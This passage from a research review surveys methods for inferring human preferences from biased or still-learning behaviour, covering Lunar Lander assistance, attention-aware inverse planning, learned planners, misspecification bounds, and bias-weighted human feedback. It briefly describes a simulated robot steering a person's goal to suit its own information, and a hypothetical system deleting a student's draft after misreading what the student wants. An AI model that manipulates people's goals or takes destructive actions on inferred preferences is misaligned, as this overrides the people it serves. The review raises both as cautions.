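This is good evidence that the slower physics is useful for helping people land. It isn't a test of learning what people want, because the rules of the game set the goal. Reddy and colleagues tested reward recovery only with simulated users whose mistaken beliefs the researchers had chosen.

### False belief, slow reactions or simplified planning?

The players may not have believed the game ran at the slower speed. A player who reacts a fifth of a second late presses the button that would have been right a fifth of a second earlier. In a slower game, the craft would have moved less in that time, so the same press would have been closer to correct. Reddy and colleagues' model has no reaction delay, so a lower game speed may be the only way it can account for late presses. *AvE* (2020), another study of assistance in this game, attributes people's difficulty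 with the game partly to the fast reactions it requires.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that players may instead know the real physics but lack the time or brainpower to plan with it, and so plan with something simpler. Research on other fast games offers some support for this. Kim and colleagues predicted people's choices better when their model limited how far ahead players planned. The planning depths they inferred also correlated with players' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that depth reflects something real about the person.

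The success of the assistance doesn't settle the question, because players also do better with quite different kinds of assistance that don't need an account of their beliefs about gravity. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a computer copilot trained by trial and error also let players switch actions faster and land more often. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed at the goal 14% of the time alone, 68.2% with one copilot and 91.7% with another that intervened more selectively.

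Players' ratings of their own understanding are also weak evidence of whether they hold false beliefs, because someone with a false belief doesn't know that it's false. When playing without assistance, they rated their intuitive understanding of the game's physics 4.58 out of 7 on average. A better test would be to pause the game and ask players where the craft will be one second later. If they believe that gravity is weaker than it is, they should get this wrong even with plenty of time to think.

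*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) provides stronger evidence that wrong internal dynamics cause errors, because it uses recordings of brain activity, whereas Reddy and colleagues had only button presses. The recordings came from rhesus monkeys while they used a brain-machine interface, which turns neural signals into movement. A mismatch between the interface and the monkeys' internal model of it explained about 65% of their movement errors.

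Richer models of behaviour can separate some of the causes. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, Straub and Rothkopf (2022) reanalysed experiments in which people followed a moving target. They estimated people's beliefs about the target's motion separately from how well people saw it, how much their movements varied and how much effort they were willing to make. But they say that a wrong internal model may still have sensory, perceptual or cognitive causes, or may come from limits on planning.

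The cause of a player's mistakes matters when an observer infers their preferences in a new task. A player who believes gravity is weaker than it is will also make mistakes when planning a flight without time pressure, but a player who just has slow reactions won't. If the observer corrects for a false belief that the slow player doesn't have, it will misread what that player wants.

### Leaving things out of the plan

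Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model simplified planning directly. They assume that a driver plans with only some of the objects on the road. If the driver leaves out a patch of ice, they plan as if the car couldn't slip there, whether or not they know that ice is slippery. The probability that the driver plans with a set of objects C is proportional to

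exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C)).

V(C) is how well a plan made with only those objects would really turn out, and |C| is the number of objects, which stands for mental effort. The last term is the bias, where nᵢ(C) counts the objects of kind i in the set and a negative λᵢ means a tendency to ignore them. For each possible set, the observer works out how likely the observed driving would be for someone planning with it, then looks for the values of λ that make the driving most probable overall.

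In one example, a simulated driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drives over one patch but avoids another, where the consequences of slipping are worse. Someone with a fixed false belief that ice isn't slippery would have no reason to treat the two patches differently. Oddly, the driver in this model needs some idea of what would happen if they ignored the ice in order to decide that it can be ignored.

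Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but their bias about parked cars less well. Drivers who hit a parked car lost 100 points and ended the episode, so they had a strong reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias, and their driving gave little evidence of that bias.

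They then gave standard inverse reinforcement learning 100 drives by a simulated driver biased to ignore ice. The method could explain the driving by extra reward for going over ice, random errors or a different discount rate. Its best fit was still noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The simulated driver used two patches of ice about equally, while the fitted one used the first and largely avoided the second. Checking the predictions would therefore have revealed the mistake, unlike in the smoker example, where a wrong account of motives predicted the behaviour perfectly.

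For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues took ten scenes from a public dataset of real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They studied 215 simulated drivers in these scenes, while the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths. Each simulated driver took only one other vehicle into account when planning, chosen partly by its position and direction of travel. The method reliably recovered the drivers' biases from about 12 minutes of driving per driver, split over 80 drives.

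The drivers were all simulated, and the observer knew the reward function throughout. Each driver also kept the same set of objects in mind for a whole drive, whereas a real driver would probably notice the ice once the car began to slide.

### People who are still learning

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's internal dynamics stay the same, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls difficult. But our beginner in the boat will probably work out the tiller within an hour. If the observer pools data from the whole hour, they will infer a belief somewhere between the first and the last, which the beginner may never have held.

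Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, instead learn how the beliefs change, by training a neural network to predict a person's next belief from what the person has done and seen so far. Twelve participants supplied training data by steering a robot arm that drifted to one side. Another ten then used the arm with and without a teaching program, which at first exaggerated the drift to make it obvious. With teaching, their commands were closer to optimal (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The researchers knew the participants' goals and couldn't observe their beliefs, so this study too is evidence about helping people with a known task.

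In some of their simulations, a robot changed a person's goal, which complicates preference learning. The simulated person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but the robot had information that only one had enough room. Because the robot could predict how the person's goal would change, it pushed hard early on to change it, which saved effort later. This was useful when the robot's information about the tray was correct. But a robot that changes people's goals to suit its own can't treat their later behaviour as independent evidence of what they wanted.

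*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) studies what an observer can infer about a person's rewards while that person is still learning which actions are best. The person sees the reward after each action, but the observer sees only the actions. For example, a recommendation system records which films someone chooses as they try different genres before settling on thrillers.

The first result needs only one assumption, that the person is a *no-regret* learner. Their regret after T choices is the total reward they have missed by not taking the best action every time. For a no-regret learner, this is at most some amount f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then use a very simple rule: guess that the person's last action is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an assistant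 acting on these guesses loses at most

1 + f(T)

in total. The assistant is always one step behind the person, so it repeats their losses and adds at most 1 for its first guess. If the person loses at most 100 over 10,000 choices, for example, the assistant loses at most 101. In a task with several states, the 1 becomes the number of states.

The observer learns which action is best, but can't learn how much better it is than the others. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else, or may enjoy all films equally. They would have no regret in either case, so no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function.

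The observer can learn more if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often the person has taken each action and inverts the Boltzmann formula to estimate the rewards. If the person's total error grows no faster than √T, the observer's grows at the same rate apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error also shrinks towards zero. The observer has to know β. The guarantee starts only once the person has tried every action, and it is weaker if some actions are very rare.

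Both guarantees cover mistakes that people grow out of. If a smoker would be better off quitting but smokes every day for thirty years, their regret grows in proportion to time, and neither guarantee applies. An observer who relied on the last action would keep inferring that the smoker wants another cigarette.

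## Learning the bias from data, or tolerating an imperfect model of it

Suppose a graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. This is an example of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An AI system that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that such a system might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

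Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every bias, so they try to learn the whole planner from data instead.

### A neural network in place of the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal the planner, so this approach needs assumptions too. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They admit that this is a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption also doesn't rule out a planner that always minimises reward, so they add a second one, either that the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

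The planner is a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the Bellman update. It takes a map and a reward function and gives the probability of each move in each square. One layer combines the values of neighbouring squares, the next selects the best move, and the network repeats this ten times. Training sets the weights used to combine the values, so the network could, for example, learn to plan as if its moves never failed.

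With such a network, researchers can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network predicts the person's moves, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards. Algorithm 1 first trains the network as a planner on tasks with known rewards, then uses that planner to infer the rewards in the other tasks. Reddy and colleagues also started from known rewards, but they learned only the person's beliefs about what actions do.

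Algorithm 2 works without known rewards. It first trains the planner network to imitate simulated optimal people, then uses it to make a first guess at the real person's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the estimated rewards together. Starting from an optimal planner builds in the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

### Does learning the planner pay?

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people in 14×14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Six of the people made no random errors: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and one planner who was overconfident and one who was underconfident that their moves would work. Another six were the same people with Boltzmann noise added. The algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations from each person, and Algorithm 1 also received the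 rewards behind 7,000 of them.

The score is the share of the maximum true reward that a helper would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards. The table gives the average score for the people without noise, for those with noise, and for all twelve.

| Observer's planner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal people | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
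| Network trained on Boltzmann people | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (no known rewards) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

The first four rows use the same kind of network, so comparing them shows what learning the planner adds. Algorithm 1 scores about 10 points higher than assuming Boltzmann noise, and Algorithm 2 scores about 7 points higher. The last row uses exact calculation instead of a network. For an optimal person, the exact planner scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

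That is true for people who make no random errors. The exact planner beat both algorithms on all six of these people, even though its assumption was wrong for five of them. But it scored only 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal person, and over all twelve people it did much worse than either algorithm. The results don't include an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise. If exact calculation raised the score for noisy people by about 9 points, as it did for people without noise, such a planner would score around 94% on them and slightly beat Algorithm 1. The verdict is plausible, but these results don't establish it.

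The average also hides the two cases where learning the bias helped most, the noisy naive person and the noisy sophisticated one. Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% and 98.8% on them, while the network that assumed Boltzmann noise scored 77.3% and 74.5%. Algorithm 2 did about as badly as the Boltzmann network on both. Algorithm 1's large gain depended on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, far more than any real person could provide.

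The scoring is also lenient. A naive person without noise often ends up at the best square, and a helper that knows which square is best can score well by going there and staying, even if it is wrong about everything else the person cares about.

### Good predictions and useless rewards

Algorithm 2 fails if it doesn't start from an optimal planner. Without that starting point, it recovered 2.6% of the available reward. The figure was the same for all twelve people, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behavior the algorithm was given.

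Yet the version without the optimal start was the best at predicting what people would do. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and compared the predicted moves with the real ones. This version was right about 69% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the full Algorithm 2. The exact planner was right only 24% of the time, though it had recovered nearly all the reward for the optimal person. Many squares have several equally good moves, so even a correct account of what someone wants may often predict the wrong move.

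A developer who compared these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the one that learned almost nothing about what people wanted. An ordinary experiment thus produced the problem that the smoker's case had shown to be possible in principle.

### How wrong can the model be?

Any planner, learned or written by hand, will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the planner leads to only a small error in the inferred rewards. They prove two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging. They describe the reward function by a set of numbers θ and measure the planner's error by the KL divergence, which is zero if the planner gives every action the right probability and grows as its probabilities move away from the right ones.

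The discouraging theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any recorded data and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose KL divergence from the model is below ε in every state, but whose inferred θ has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person behaves as the model predicts, except that they hugely overrate a tiny range of actions around the ones in the data. An example is a driver who irrationally likes turning the wheel by exactly 31.4 degrees, watched by an observer who has recorded only that turn. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions and not others almost identical to them.

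The encouraging theorem says that, averaged over possible datasets,

(squared error in θ) ≤ (2/c) × (KL divergence between the person and the model).

It requires *strong log-concavity*, which means the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least c as θ changes. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone switch from vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. This isn't always true. Hong and colleagues give a 3×3 grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

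Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. For a Boltzmann chooser with two options and β = 1, c is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If one option can be better by as much as 5, p can reach 99.3%, so c is about 0.0066 and 2/c is about 300. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then allow a squared error as large as 3.

The theorem is also hard to apply in practice, because it measures the divergence between the person's behavior and what the model predicts *given the true reward function*, which the observer doesn't know. A developer could fit the Boltzmann model almost perfectly to the smoker's records and still not know how large this divergence is.

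In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the assumed model of the human was nearly right. They then collected play from 10 people in Lunar Lander, the game from Reddy and colleagues' study, and trained a network to imitate them as a group. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The task was to infer the landing pad's location from their play. As the researchers gradually moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the human imitation, the error in the inferred location fell, and they saw no sign of a small model error causing a terrible inference.

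This is encouraging, but the test was easy in some ways. The observer had only one number to infer, and each new model mixed in more of the correct one. Researchers who improve a model by adding one bias at a time have no guarantee that each addition moves it straight towards the correct model.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate with unlimited data. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise will still infer rewards with the right optimal policies if, in every state, the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever pattern their other errors follow. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, because the action they take most often isn't the best one. If the observer needs the right ranking of all policies, the only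 error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors.

The results are much worse if the observer has the wrong discount factor γ. Suppose a person can run an errand that costs them 90 now and pays 100 at the next step, and that they also enjoy it slightly, for a reward of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the errand is worth

−90 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.5 = 0.5,

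so they run it slightly more often than not. An observer who knows the payments but assumes γ = 0.91 would explain the same behaviour by an enjoyment of −0.5, because

−90 + 0.91 × 100 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The observer concludes that the person dislikes the errand. A helper that used this inferred reward with the person's real discount factor would turn the errand down. If the payments were ten times as large, assuming a discount factor of 0.901 would be enough to cause the same mistake.

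Wrong beliefs about the dynamics do similar damage. A bet with a 10% chance of winning 90 and a 90% chance of losing 10 is worth nothing on average, but an observer who thinks the chance of winning is 11% would value it at 1.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor γ may not give nearly correct rewards, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2023. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they are opposites. They prove that if the assumed γ or the assumed dynamics are wrong at all, the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5. For γ, the proof requires only that the person's actions have some effect on where they end up. This is a problem because researchers often choose γ somewhat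 arbitrarily.

Hong and colleagues' result only appears to conflict with this. They prove that a wrong γ changes behaviour by at most an amount proportional to the mistake, but this limit also grows with the largest possible reward. For two actions, rewards of up to 100, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it allows a KL divergence of about 440, which rules out almost nothing. They also measure reward errors by plain distance, which makes the mistake about the errand small beside payments of 90 and 100, even though it reverses the decision. Skalse and Abate object to plain distance for this reason, and because doubling every reward creates a large distance without changing any decision.

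Still, these negative results describe the worst case. The person in the example loses only 0.5 if the helper declines the errand. Skalse and Abate also note that some of the impossibility results may disappear if the observer can rule out enough reward functions in advance.

### Fitting β to the person

A wrong β does no lasting harm to a Boltzmann observer with unlimited data, but it can do a lot of harm when data are scarce. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If someone mistakenly chooses an option with a reward 2 lower than the best option's, the probability of that choice under their true reward function is at most exp(−2β). This bound is 14% for an observer who assumes β = 1 and about 0.005% for one who assumes β = 5, so a single mistake will lead the second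 observer to nearly rule out the true reward function.

They propose asking people to pursue a known goal and seeing how often those people fall short. In simulations, they fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. This uses the same kind of information as Algorithm 1, but far less of it, because the observer has to learn only one number.

They simulated biased people by altering the Bellman update, as Chan and colleagues had done. Fitting β gave better results than the usual default of 1 for people who were short-sighted and for people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists. The best β for an optimist varied with their reward function, so a value fitted on one task didn't carry over to the next. For a short-sighted person, the best β stayed about the same across reward functions. For both biases where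 fitting helped, an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better than one who fitted β.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people on a grid navigation task. Slippery controls made it hard to demonstrate a good route, but comparing two routes was easy. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations and made little difference for the comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, because the system could then rely on comparisons from people who were bad at demonstrating. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense.

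### Discounting biased answers one at a time

Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β when they train a language model on human feedback. Another language model judges how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is D, the comparison gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(τ − D))),

where τ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In their main experiment k was 30 and τ was 0.4, so an answer with D = 0.3 got a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 got 0.05.

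One example from Horter and colleagues is the Linda problem. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The main dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated the human feedback, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer.

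The language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training and 67.6% afterwards. With a fixed β of 0.1 or 1, it chose correctly only about 1.7% of the time. We would expect this from the smoker's case, where changing β didn't help either. With separate values of β, the single correct label outweighs the three biased ones if its β is more than three times theirs, so the method works only if some people resist the bias.

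The improvement also depends on how often the judge is right. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points over a fixed β for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The judge has to assess the answer, not just the question. In a smaller dataset of 205 questions, a version that considered only whether the question invited bias scored 9.4%, while one that considered only the chosen answer scored 54.6%.

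Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer regardless of what anyone wants. It is weaker for smoking or donuts, where the model could call a choice biased only by first assuming what the person ought to prefer.
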